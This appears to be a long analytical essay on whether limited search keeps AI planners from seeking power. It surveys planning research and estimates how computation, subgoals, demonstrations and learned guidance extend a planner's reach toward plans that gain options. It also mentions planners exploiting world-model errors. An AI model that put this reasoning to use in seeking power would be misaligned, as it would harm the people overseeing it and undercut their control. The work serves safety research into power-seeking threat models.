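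Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why an AI might never consider a rogue plan. It may be like an employee who has never thought of embezzling money and would reject the idea at once, or like a sociopath who feels no guilt and would gladly rob an elderly neighbour but hasn't thought of it. He worries more about relying on the second case, because people's safety would then depend on a superintelligent AI continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

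If Thorstad is right, capable planners will mostly resemble the employee. Something other than weak search would keep them from seeking power, and more computation alone would not change that. Carlsmith's conditions also allow a mixed case, in which a planner rejects the crude plans it can find today but would accept a better one.

### Raising the budget with the objective fixed

Researchers could help separate these views by keeping a planner's objective and world model fixed, raising its search budget step by step, and checking whether the plans it chooses give it more options. The planner should gain more options as the budget grows if weak search is the main obstacle, but extra search should make little difference if the objective is the obstacle.

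The door example shows how the results might look for random shooting. In the second column of the table, the researchers shuffle all the rewards. In the third, 90% of the objectives give the highest reward to a near end state, as a designer might intend, and the researchers shuffle only the rest.

| Random sequences per decision | Door opened, all rewards shuffled | Door opened, 90% of objectives favour a near state |
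|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 10 million | 21% | 2.1% |
| 100 million | 75% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | 97% | 9.7% |

Both columns rise, so a rise alone wouldn't show that most realistic goals lead to power-seeking. The level at which the curve flattens is more informative, but reaching it could take an enormous budget.

A flat curve could also mislead, because with a five-step horizon the planner never opens the door at any budget, whatever its goal. Researchers would therefore need a control objective that the planner can satisfy only by opening the door. If it fails on that objective too, they can't tell from the test whether the planner would seek the power.

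Researchers would also have to use the same measure of options at every search budget, such as the number of states a fixed reference planner can reach, because an agent's sub-optimal POWER rises as its planning improves, even if the agent stays in the same state. They would then have to carry out the chosen plans in the real environment or an accurate simulator, because a larger search may find plans that gain options only in a faulty world model.

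A version that takes less compute would add a hand-written plan for gaining power to the planner's candidates, which needs only one extra rollout. In the door example, this plan would be the ten actions that open the door, followed by a final step to the best state behind it. If the planner gives this plan the best score, its objective favours the plan, and limited search had kept the planner from finding it. A worse score would be less conclusive, because a larger search might still find a safer or faster route to power that the same objective would favour.

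## How far more computation extends a flat planner's reach

Evaluating a hand-written plan takes only one extra rollout, but a planner that has to find the plan itself may need millions. More computation can reduce what Cai and colleagues call search error, but it can't correct a world model's wrong predictions.

### Exact predictions with the same search budget

Gao and colleagues separated these two problems by removing the prediction errors. They first planned with the small world model of Maes and colleagues, using the cross-entropy method with 9,000 rollouts per decision. They then replaced the model's predictions with the simulator that runs the task, so the predicted outcome of every candidate plan matched its actual outcome. They kept the same search budget and the same scoring rule, which compares a learned encoding of the final state with that of the goal picture.

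The test covered 600 episodes each of Two-Room, in which an agent has to reach a goal through a doorway, and OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm has to move a cube. With exact predictions, success on the cube task rose from 66.2% to 76.8%, which removed about a third of the failures. In Two-Room, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also logged the planner's candidates at two replanning steps. In 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes and 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes, no candidate at either step reached the goal. When a set did include successful candidates, they typically made up more than 90% of it, and the scoring rule almost always ranked one of them first. The planner therefore rarely rejected a good plan it had found.

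Gao and colleagues call these search failures, but more computation might not fix them. The cross-entropy method uses the score to choose its elites, so a misleading score can lead the search away from the doorway before any candidate gets through. Two changes that added no rollouts helped more than exact predictions did.

The first change gave the planner a better starting point. The planner searched 3,000 demonstrations for the one whose start and goal most resembled its own, and centred its first round of samples on that demonstration's actions. The second change added another score, which Gao and colleagues trained on demonstrations to recognize actions that suit a given start and goal.

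| Planner, all with 9,000 rollouts per decision | Two-Room | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictions | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Exact predictions | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| Learned predictions, start from a demonstration | 98.2% | 88.3% |
| Learned predictions, additional score | 98.8% | 76.8% |
| Learned predictions, both changes | 99.2% | 94.7% |

In Two-Room, the additional score fixed most of the failures even though the search still started from the same place, which suggests that the original score was a large part of the problem. On the cube task, the starting point mattered more. A demonstration can also mislead the search. Starting from one lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8% on a task where a jointed arm has to reach a target, so the full method includes a check that switches this feature off.

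A good starting point can help a planner avoid the limits that Gao and colleagues proved for blind search, but only if the planner samples close enough to that point. Suppose a plan has ten numbers and succeeds if it lies within 0.1 of a hidden target. The planner retrieves a plan within 0.05 of the target, but it returns the average of its 30 best candidates, so one good candidate isn't enough. If it samples with noise of standard deviation 0.01 around the retrieved plan, each new sample has at least a 99% chance of succeeding, so the average will too. With a standard deviation of 1, almost none of the new samples succeed, and the average will probably miss the target.

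These results come from two tasks, one search budget and one original scoring rule, and Gao and colleagues make no claim about larger budgets. If the results also held for plans to gain power, a planner's examples could matter more than its number of rollouts. A planner whose demonstrations showed people building companies or buying computing hardware could start its search near such a plan without extra computation, but the experiment included no demonstrations of this kind.

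### Success at longer horizons

Planners that do well on short tasks can fail almost completely on longer versions of the same task. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* introduced a planner called GRASP and compared several planners on pushing a T-shaped block into position, with 500 trials per setting.

| Planning horizon | Cross-entropy method | Gradient descent | GRASP |
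|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 steps | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 steps | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 70 steps | 7.8% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 80 steps | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

With a horizon of 10 steps, the cross-entropy method succeeded every time. Between 40 and 80 steps, its success rate halved about every 9 steps on average, while GRASP's halved about every 16. Horizon length alone doesn't explain the fall, since at 30 steps the cross-entropy method solved every trial of a maze task but only 76% of trials with the block.

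The planners had plenty of time. At 80 steps, the median successful run took 132 seconds for the cross-entropy method and 59 seconds for GRASP. Every planner was also tuned separately for each horizon, so poor settings probably don't explain the fall.

GRASP differs from an ordinary gradient planner in what it adjusts. An ordinary planner changes only the actions and works out the states by running the world model from start to finish. GRASP adjusts the intermediate states as well. It begins with noisy points along a straight line from the start to the goal, and then looks for actions that would connect them. Its objective is

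$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert F(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert F(\bar s_t,a_t)-g\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the world model, $g$ is the encoded goal, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second sum. The first sum penalizes gaps between each state and the one the model predicts from the state before it. The second pulls every predicted state towards the goal. The bar over $s_t$ means that the planner treats this state as fixed when it computes gradients. Every term involves only one model step, so a graphics processor can evaluate all the steps at once.

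A straight line to the goal may run through a wall, and small adjustments might never move the line around it. GRASP therefore adds random noise to the states at every update. After every 100 updates, it takes some ordinary gradient steps on a full rollout, so that the actions actually lead to the goal in the model. At a horizon of 40 steps, leaving out the noise lowered success from 59.0% to 54.8%, and leaving out the full rollouts lowered it to 1.6%.

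The paper explains part of the advantage with a simple case in which the next state is $As_t + Ba_t$, for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. Suppose the dynamics multiply a disturbance in some direction by $\lambda > 1$ at each step, and the actions can push in that direction with strength $\mu$. The steepest curvature of the ordinary planner's objective is then at least

$$2\mu^2\lambda^{2(T-1)}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1.1, going from 40 steps to 80 multiplies this quantity by about 2,000. Gradient descent has to take much smaller steps on such a steep surface to avoid overshooting. When the planner can adjust the states too, the curvature has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the horizon. But the proof doesn't cover the flattest directions of the objective, which can also make gradient descent slow. In the experiment, GRASP's success still fell steeply as the horizon grew.

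In all these results, a trial counted as a success if the learned world model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, whether or not the plan would have worked in the real task. True success rates could be lower, especially for long plans, because prediction errors accumulate.

The researchers also found that a tiny change to an encoded state could make their world models predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step by doing nothing. GRASP holds the states fixed in its gradients to avoid exploiting such errors. A planner with more computation and no such precaution might find more plans that only appear to reach its goal, including plans that only appear to gain power.

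### Tree search compared with MPPI

The planners above mostly change whole action sequences. A tree search instead keeps a promising beginning and tries different ways to continue it. Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared tree search with MPPI in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm packs objects into a shelf or stacks them, and one bad early placement can make the task impossible to finish.

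Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, starts at the current state and works its way down a tree of simulated actions. At each state, it picks the next state $v$ with the highest value of

$$Q(v)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N(v)+1}}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average result of earlier simulations through $v$, and $N$ counts visits. The constant $C$ sets how strongly the search favours states it has rarely tried. After each simulation, the planner updates the averages along the path it took.

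A robot has infinitely many possible placements, so the search can't try them all. It adds a new action at a state only while the number of actions tried there is below $kN^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that state and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, for example, it would try up to 10 actions after 100 visits and up to 100 after 10,000. Most of the search therefore goes into states that have looked promising.

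In one stacking task, the robot could succeed only by placing a pink mug first, because another object had to rest on it later. The tree search gave this action a value of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the alternatives. A plan for gaining power could similarly include an early step that is useful only later.

| Method | Shelf packing: plans found in training | Shelf packing: success on new layouts | Stacking: plans found in training | Stacking: success on new layouts |
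|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 12 | 13.3% | 3 | 13.3% |
| Tree search | 463 | 80.0% | 34 | 66.7% |

Saha and colleagues used both methods only during training, to search a physics simulator for successful plans. They then trained neural networks on the results, and the networks controlled the robot without search. The success rates therefore measure what the networks learned from each search, not how well either method would plan with a learned world model.

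Several other differences favoured the tree search. It repeatedly retrained the network that proposed its actions, while MPPI sampled from the original version. The tree search's success rate on new shelf-packing layouts fell to 6.7% when the researchers replaced the learned proposals with simple rules and random placements, and to zero when they fixed the number of actions the search could try at each state.

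Each action in the tree was also a macro-action, a complete grasp and placement. Packing a shelf takes few of these, whereas a flat planner would have to choose every small movement of the arm. The experiment shows that a better search method can find many more long plans, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the tree.

### What a guarantee costs

How much computation would a planner need to be sure of a nearly optimal choice? Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, answered this for planners that can query a simulator. Their algorithm tries each of $k$ actions $C$ times from the current state, does the same from every state it reaches, and continues to a depth of $H$ steps. It then works backwards with

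$$\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{h-1}(s_i')\right]$$

where $\hat V_h(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ with $h$ steps left, and $s_i'$ are the sampled next states. The values at the bottom of the tree are zero.

The running time is of order $(kC)^H$. It doesn't depend on the number of states in the world, so the planner can ignore almost all of them and still choose well. But the running time grows exponentially with the depth $H$.

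The search depth $H$ depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent ignores later rewards once they can make up at most a tenth of the largest possible return, it needs $\gamma^H \le 0.1$, which means 22 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 230 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. If every action has a predictable result, one sample per action is enough. With five actions, the tree then has about $2\times10^{15}$ branches at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{161}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

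The strongest power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues hold as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the search depth this algorithm needs then grows without limit. Extreme patience gives an agent more reason to keep its options open, but also makes it much harder for a planner to imitate the optimal agent by exhaustive search.

The guarantee takes far more computation when outcomes are random. With $\gamma = 0.9$, five actions, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed loss of 1, the proof's formulas require a depth of 79 steps and about 57 billion samples of each action at every state. These numbers are conservative, and practical planners use far fewer samples without the guarantee.

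Kearns and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in simulator calls on every problem. They imagine a tree of states in which two actions lead to two new states at each of $H$ levels, and only one of the $2^H$ final states carries a reward. Every simulator call returns zero reward until the planner happens to try that state. Any planner that guarantees a nearly optimal choice therefore needs on the order of $2^H$ calls.

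Gao and colleagues proved their limit for planners that see only the cost of each complete plan. The proof here covers planners that can also see every state along the way and restart the simulator from any of them. This extra access doesn't help, because no intermediate state shows which branch is right. The door example is easier, since a step-by-step search can discard its dead ends.

Real worlds often have structure that a planner can use. If several action sequences lead to the same state, the planner can merge them and examine that state once. With only $N_0$ reachable states, the merged tree has a size of order $N_0H$, which grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Kearns and colleagues also suggest taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. In one version, this reduces the running time to its square root, which is still exponential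 in depth.

### The effective horizon

Many tasks are much easier than the worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, developed a measure of how much easier, based on a simple algorithm for tasks with predictable results. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ rollouts of random actions to the end of the task, and averages the returns. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

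For a task of $T$ steps with $A$ actions per step, this takes $T^2A^km$ simulated steps in total. Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of rollouts that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon and the resulting cost are

$$H=\min_k\,(k+\log_A m_k), \qquad \text{cost}=T^2A^H.$$

In the worst case, any algorithm needs about $TA^T/2$ steps. A task whose effective horizon is much shorter than its length is therefore much easier than that length suggests.

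If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the whole task, because random rollouts almost never find that sequence. If every correct action earns a reward instead, the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the task. It stays just as short if the agent receives all those rewards at the end. A long delay is therefore no obstacle in itself if random behaviour tends to turn out better after a good first action than after a bad one.

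Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 video games and grid worlds that were small enough for a program to list every state. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the best average result when followed by random play. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$ steps of experience for a task of this size, but two common learning algorithms solved it in fewer than 1.5 million steps. Across the tasks that one of these algorithms solved, predictions based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience the algorithm needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

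These results concern learning by trial and error, but the calculation also applies to a planner that runs its trials in an accurate world model. It is less clear how well it extends to plans for gaining power. The games had at most 200 steps, and researchers chose most of them as benchmarks for learning algorithms, so they may be easier than a typical problem of the same length.

Random rollouts can also undervalue power. In the door example, suppose a planner tries every ten-action sequence but values the open door at the average result of a random last choice. The 100 rewards behind the door average about 0.5, while the best of the three near end states is worth 0.75 on average. The planner would open the door in about 13% of reward draws, compared with 97% for an optimal planner. POWER measures what an agent can get by choosing well among its options, and a random rollout leaves out that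 choice. If the planner also searched the last choice exhaustively, it would open the door as often as the optimal planner.

### From computing power to plan length

These formulas make it possible to estimate how much further a planner could reach with more computation. Suppose exactly one sequence of $L$ actions works, with $A$ possible actions at each step and no partial credit. Random shooting then needs about $0.69A^L$ samples for even odds of finding it. If the number of samples per decision grows by a factor of $g$ every year, the length of plan it can find grows by

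$$\frac{\log g}{\log A}\ \text{steps per year}.$$

The growth rates in the table are made up for illustration. The column for 100 actions roughly represents a movement described by two numbers, each of which must be accurate to one part in ten.

| Yearly growth in samples | Steps gained per year, 2 actions | Steps gained per year, 5 actions | Steps gained per year, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
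| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.50 |

With 9,000 samples and five actions per step, random shooting has even odds of finding a plan of just under six actions. If the number of samples grew fourfold every year, it would take almost five years to reach even odds for the ten-action door, and nearly six more years for a door that needed fifteen actions. Progress could be slower, because developers might use some of the additional computing power for larger world models, which need more computation for each rollout.

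When a planner receives partial credit, in the form of a reward for every correct action, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues implies that total computation grows roughly as $T^3$ with task length $T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If available computation grew fourfold each year, the longest task the planner could solve would then lengthen by about 59% a year, from 10 steps to 40 after three years. Without partial credit, the same growth would take it from 10 steps to fewer than 13.

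A plan for gaining power could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how much credit the objective gives for each stage.

A planner can also do much more computation on the same hardware by taking more time. An agent that makes business decisions, for example, might have a day for each one. Saha and colleagues' tree search for shelf packing ran for 47.7 hours on one graphics card. If drawing 9,000 samples takes one second, a day allows about 780 million. With five possible actions at each step, this extends the reach of random shooting to about thirteen actions.

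## How subgoals and learned guidance shorten the search

A planner that combines units larger than single actions can find longer plans in a fraction of a second than random shooting can find in a day, if earlier training has supplied the right units.

### The door example with macro-actions

The ten actions that open the door can be split into two halves, with a menu of five macro-actions for each half. A macro-action is a fixed sequence of five basic actions. If both menus contain the right sequence, the planner has to try only $5 \times 5 = 25$ combinations instead of 9,765,625. About 100 more rollouts let it compare the end states behind the door. With fewer than 130 rollouts in total, it opens the door in 97% of reward draws, as often as an optimal planner does.

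The whole reduction in search comes from whatever put the right sequences on the menus, such as recordings of someone opening a similar door. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, so a menu of five random ones has a 1 in 625 chance of containing the right one. The chance that both menus contain the right one is 1 in 390,625. Each pair of menus gives 25 combinations to try, so a planner that kept drawing new random menus would need about 25 × 390,625 = 9,765,625 tries, about as many as one that searched the basic actions directly.

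Subgoals shorten the search in a different way. If the planner knew which state it should be in after five actions, it could search for the two halves separately, which takes at most 3,125 + 3,125 = 6,250 sequences. In general, splitting a plan of $L$ actions into $k$ equal parts with known subgoals changes the number of sequences from

$$A^L \quad\text{to}\quad k\,A^{L/k}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions per step. With 9,000 random samples for each half, the planner has an 89% chance of finding the way through the door, up from 0.09%. But it has to know the halfway state in advance, and nothing in the scores of failed plans reveals it.

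### Planning at two levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* combines macro-actions and subgoals in a planner called HWM. HWM uses two world models that share one encoding of camera images. The low-level model $F^{(1)}$ predicts the result of a basic action, and the high-level model $F^{(2)}$ predicts the result of a macro-action, which covers a longer stretch of time.

The macro-actions come from recordings without labels for tasks or rewards. The training software picks a few moments, called waypoints, from a recording. A neural network compresses all the actions between two waypoints into a short list of numbers, the macro-action. The high-level model then learns to predict the encoded image at the next waypoint from the current image and the macro-action. For a robot arm, each macro-action has four numbers, and the training segments last up to four seconds.

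To act, the planner repeats these steps:

1. Encode the current image as $z_1$ and the goal picture as $z_g$.
2. Search for the macro-actions $l_{1:H}$ that minimize $\lVert z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H}; z_1)\rVert_1$.
3. Take the first state that the high-level model predicts along this plan, $\tilde z_1$, as the subgoal.
4. Search for the basic actions $a_{1:h}$ that minimize $\lVert \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h}; z_1)\rVert_1$.
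5. Execute the first action or first few, take a new image, and plan again.

These macro-actions encode only the change that some sequence of actions would produce. Unlike those in the door example, the robot can't execute them directly, so the low-level planner still has to find suitable actions. If the door example used this kind of macro-action, the planner would try 25 combinations of them and then search up to 3,125 basic sequences for each half of the plan.

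### Results on a robot, a block and mazes

The researchers compared HWM with a flat planner on a real robot arm and in two simulations. Both planners used the same kind of low-level model. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

| Task | Flat planner | Hierarchical planner |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
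| Robot: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, medium distance | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, long distance | 44% | 83% |

The cup and box results cover 50 trials each. The robot received only one picture of the finished scene. The flat planner failed at picking up an object, a non-greedy task, with 36,000 six-step rollouts per decision, or 216,000 model predictions. HWM needed about 98,000 predictions.

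A flat planner could fail here because its world model can't predict a grasp or because its search never reaches one. To find out which, the researchers gave the flat planner an intermediate goal for each trial, a picture of the arm at the point of grasping the object. With the same world model, its success rose from 0% to 80% for both objects, so the model's predictions were already good enough. HWM also reached 80% with these pictures, compared with 70% on the cup and 60% on the box when it had to generate its own subgoals.

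Giving the planner one picture per trial removed most of its failures. A person or another AI system might similarly help a weak planner by listing the stages of a plan for gaining power, if the planner's world model could predict each stage.

On Push-T, the researchers also varied the search budget from 150 to 1,500 samples per round and from 10 to 40 rounds. HWM matched or beat the flat planner with as little as a third of the computation. The flat planner's 17% at 75 steps came from 20,000 rollouts per plan, although the tests went up to 60,000, so the extra rollouts apparently didn't help. But this range is narrow. In the door example, going from 1,500 total samples to 60,000 would extend random shooting's reach by only 2.3 actions.

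A larger world model didn't help the flat planner either. With 98 million parameters, the flat planner solved 15% of the 75-step cases, while HWM solved 61% with 94 million parameters across both levels. The maze results are less clear, because in a separate comparison in the paper the flat planner scored 63% on long mazes instead of 44%.

A coarser time scale wasn't enough on its own. The high-level maze planner solved only 37% of long mazes when it searched over full lists of basic actions instead of compressed macro-actions. On the robot, macro-actions of more than four numbers led to subgoals that were harder for the low-level planner to reach.

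### When hierarchy makes planning worse

Adding a high level can also hurt. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) added one to the small world model of Maes and colleagues and left the original model unchanged. They tested it on Push-T and reported the best settings they found for each planner.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
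| Hierarchical, free search over macro-actions | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hierarchical, search near training data | – | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Same, with subgoals fixed at the start | – | 64.0% | 22.0% |

When the researchers took subgoals from real recordings, the low-level planner succeeded in 73.3% of the 50-step cases, so it wasn't the main problem. They then measured the squared errors of the high-level model's predictions for two successive waypoints. The errors were 0.081 and 0.216 with the macro-actions from a real recording, and 0.347 and 0.011 with those the search selected. The model predicted that the selected macro-actions would end almost exactly at the goal, but the first waypoint, which the low-level planner had to aim for, was badly wrong.

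Such errors are possible because a macro-action is just a list of numbers, and the high-level model wasn't trained to make accurate predictions for most lists, which don't correspond to anything in the training data. Caselli and colleagues therefore made the planner sample only near macro-actions from real recordings. This improved the hierarchical planner at both distances, but at 50 steps it beat the flat planner only when it also chose all its subgoals at the start and kept to them. At 75 steps, keeping to the original subgoals made the hierarchical planner worse, probably because the planner couldn't correct a bad forecast.

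HWM restricts its search more mildly. It starts from the average and spread of 4,096 macro-actions from training and cuts off the most extreme 2% of values at each end. In *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead train the macro-actions to follow a standard bell curve, so that randomly sampling from that curve mostly produces familiar ones. With goals 100 steps away on Push-T, their planner succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 31% for HWM and 20% for a flat planner.

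These restrictions make hierarchical planners more reliable, but they also confine the search to plans made of familiar pieces.

### Levels that leave out detail

HWM's two levels use the same encoding of the world, although a long-range plan rarely needs as much detail as the next movement. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) gave each level its own encoding and trained all levels together. Each higher level has to predict further ahead, so it tends to drop details it can't predict that far.

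Their clearest result comes from a maze in which a simulated four-legged "ant" has to walk to a goal. The higher levels kept track of the ant's position but lost much of the information about its legs. A planner with one level reached the goal in 18% of cases, compared with 39% for two levels and 73% for three. The three-level planner also used less computation than the one-level planner. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%.

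Part of the gain came from a better score. In the lowest level's encoding, almost every place far from the goal looked equally distant, so a gradient planner had no slope to follow. In the higher levels' encodings, the distance to the goal rose smoothly along the corridors. But when the researchers used a flat search, with no subgoals, and took only the score from a higher level of the three-level model, success reached just 22%, so most of the improvement required subgoals as well.

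Subgoals helped because progress toward the next one was easier to see. Zhang and colleagues followed expert routes in four simulated tasks and measured how steadily the planner's cost fell, on a scale where 1 means it never rose. The score was 0.89 to 1.00 when the cost was based on the next subgoal, and 0.48 to 0.75 when it was based on the final goal. Good subgoals can therefore split a non-greedy task into several nearly greedy ones.

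If this carried over to gaining power, a high-level model might track an agent's bank balance or number of servers and ignore individual keystrokes. It would also need long recordings. On Push-T, adding a third level made planning much worse, probably because the episodes were so short that the three-level model could use only 58% of the training data that the flat model used. A model of how companies grow over several years would presumably need records of that length.

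### Value functions

A planner can also take account of distant consequences without simulating them. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe the planner that Cai and colleagues later used for their three-step plans. For the estimate $\hat v$ of what lies beyond the horizon, it uses a learned terminal value function $Q$. The training target for $Q$ at time $t$ is

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\,\bar Q(z_{t+1},\,p(z_{t+1}))$$

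Here $r_t$ is the reward the agent received, $p$ is a learned policy that suggests the next action, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of $Q$. Each state's value depends on the next state's value, so repeated training carries information about a late reward back to earlier states.

In the door example, suppose the training data include one run through the door to a high reward. At first, only the last choice has a high value. In an idealized learner that updates every state once per round, the tenth action gets a high value in the next round, and the first action gets one nine rounds later. A planner with a horizon of one step can then open the door with only 50 model predictions, by checking five actions at each of ten steps.

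If the data contains no run that reaches a high-value state, there is no high value to carry back to earlier states. A million random runs would have only about a 10% chance of including such a run, but a single demonstration by a person would be enough.

Value functions can also avoid the mistake of random rollouts, which undervalue the open door. The target for $Q$ uses the learned policy's choice, so the value of an open door can reflect the best result a skilled agent would reach from there.

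A value function for one goal may be useless for another. Sommer and Schilling trained a network to estimate remaining travel time with the goal as an input, so the same network works for many goals. This makes a planner more retargetable, in Turner and Tadepalli's terms, because a new goal can lead the planner to a different distant outcome without new training.

### Learned proposals and trained optimizers

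Hansen and colleagues' planner draws some of its candidate sequences from the learned policy and the rest from a Gaussian. Even a mediocre policy can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to find a long plan. The table shows how many samples give a 50% chance of finding the ten-action door, depending on how likely the policy is to choose the right action at each step.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Samples needed for even odds |
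|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 billion |
| 20% (random choice) | 6.8 million |
| 30% | 117,000 |
| 50% | 710 |
| 90% | 2 |

Raising the chance of choosing each right action from 20% to 50% reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 9,500. Matching that gain with more computation alone would take over six and a half years if the number of samples grew fourfold every year. If training has instead made the right actions less likely than they would be under random choice, the planner needs about a thousand times as many samples.

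Sommer and Schilling went further and trained the search procedure itself. Their planner, RP1, starts with a plan in which every action is zero. It runs the plan through the world model, estimates the remaining travel time from the final state to the goal, and calculates how small changes to the actions would alter that estimate. A neural network uses this information to revise the plan. The network was trained on many starts and goals inside the world model to learn which revisions work.

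RP1 uses nine rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method. In the two-room maze with goals 100 steps away, RP1 succeeded in 99.3% of cases, while the cross-entropy method succeeded in 73.0% using the same estimate of travel time. When moving a cube to a goal 100 steps away, RP1 succeeded in 85.3% of cases and the cross-entropy method in 77.7%. RP1 planned 13 times faster when one planner ran alone and 67 times faster when 50 ran at once. These speedups are smaller than the thousandfold reduction in rollouts because a graphics processor can run many samples in parallel.

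Developers have to retrain RP1 for every world model and goal distance. RP1 also learned to exploit errors in the world model, which sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to a robot hand that had missed it. The researchers let RP1 act, trained the world model on the results and then retrained RP1. With goals 25 steps away, this raised RP1's success rate from 92.7% to 95.0%.

Counting rollouts per decision can be misleading if limited search is supposed to keep a planner from gaining power. By that count, RP1, which did much of its search during training, would look about a thousand times more limited than the cross-entropy method, although it solves more of the distant tasks.

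### Long action sequences without search

Some agents do all their planning in training. The Dreamer systems use a world model to train a policy. Sommer and Schilling point out that they don't search through the model when they act. Their best-known test is collecting a diamond in Minecraft. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or around 24,000 steps at 20 steps per second. The player first has to gather materials and make better and better tools, including an iron pickaxe.

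*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a specially designed sequence of training tasks. Every DreamerV3 agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Several other algorithms got as far as making an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from recordings and then practised inside that model, without playing the game itself. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. It did better than agents that only imitated recordings, and clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data.

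Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, even though a flat search over the 24,000 basic actions involved would be hopeless. A small search budget therefore doesn't rule out long, coordinated behaviour. But Dreamer 4 was trained to get the diamond, so the result doesn't show that an agent would discover an equally long plan that nobody had trained it to carry out.

Researchers regularly measure how the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows over time, but mainly for agents built on language models, which usually don't search through a separate world model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives such agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task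 length at which a fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at 50%.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. The estimate was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May, the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the figures cover only software tasks.

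In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

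According to the same article, task length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, an eightfold increase per year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For a flat planner that gets partial credit, computation grows roughly with the cube of task length, so making its tasks eight times longer every year would multiply the computation needed by about 500 each year. The comparison is loose because hours of human work aren't steps in a plan, but it suggests that better training and tools can extend an agent's reach much faster than a larger search budget would.

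Training works best where a program can quickly check the result. Agents may therefore improve faster at ways of gaining power that are easy to check, such as earning money, than at those that take a long time to confirm, such as winning people's lasting trust.

### Which distant plans learned guidance finds

Learned guidance makes distant plans easier to find only if they resemble the training data or were rewarded in training. If neither menu in the door example contains the right sequence, a planner that uses only macro-actions will never open the door, however often it tries the 25 combinations. Random shooting would still have a 0.09% chance per decision.

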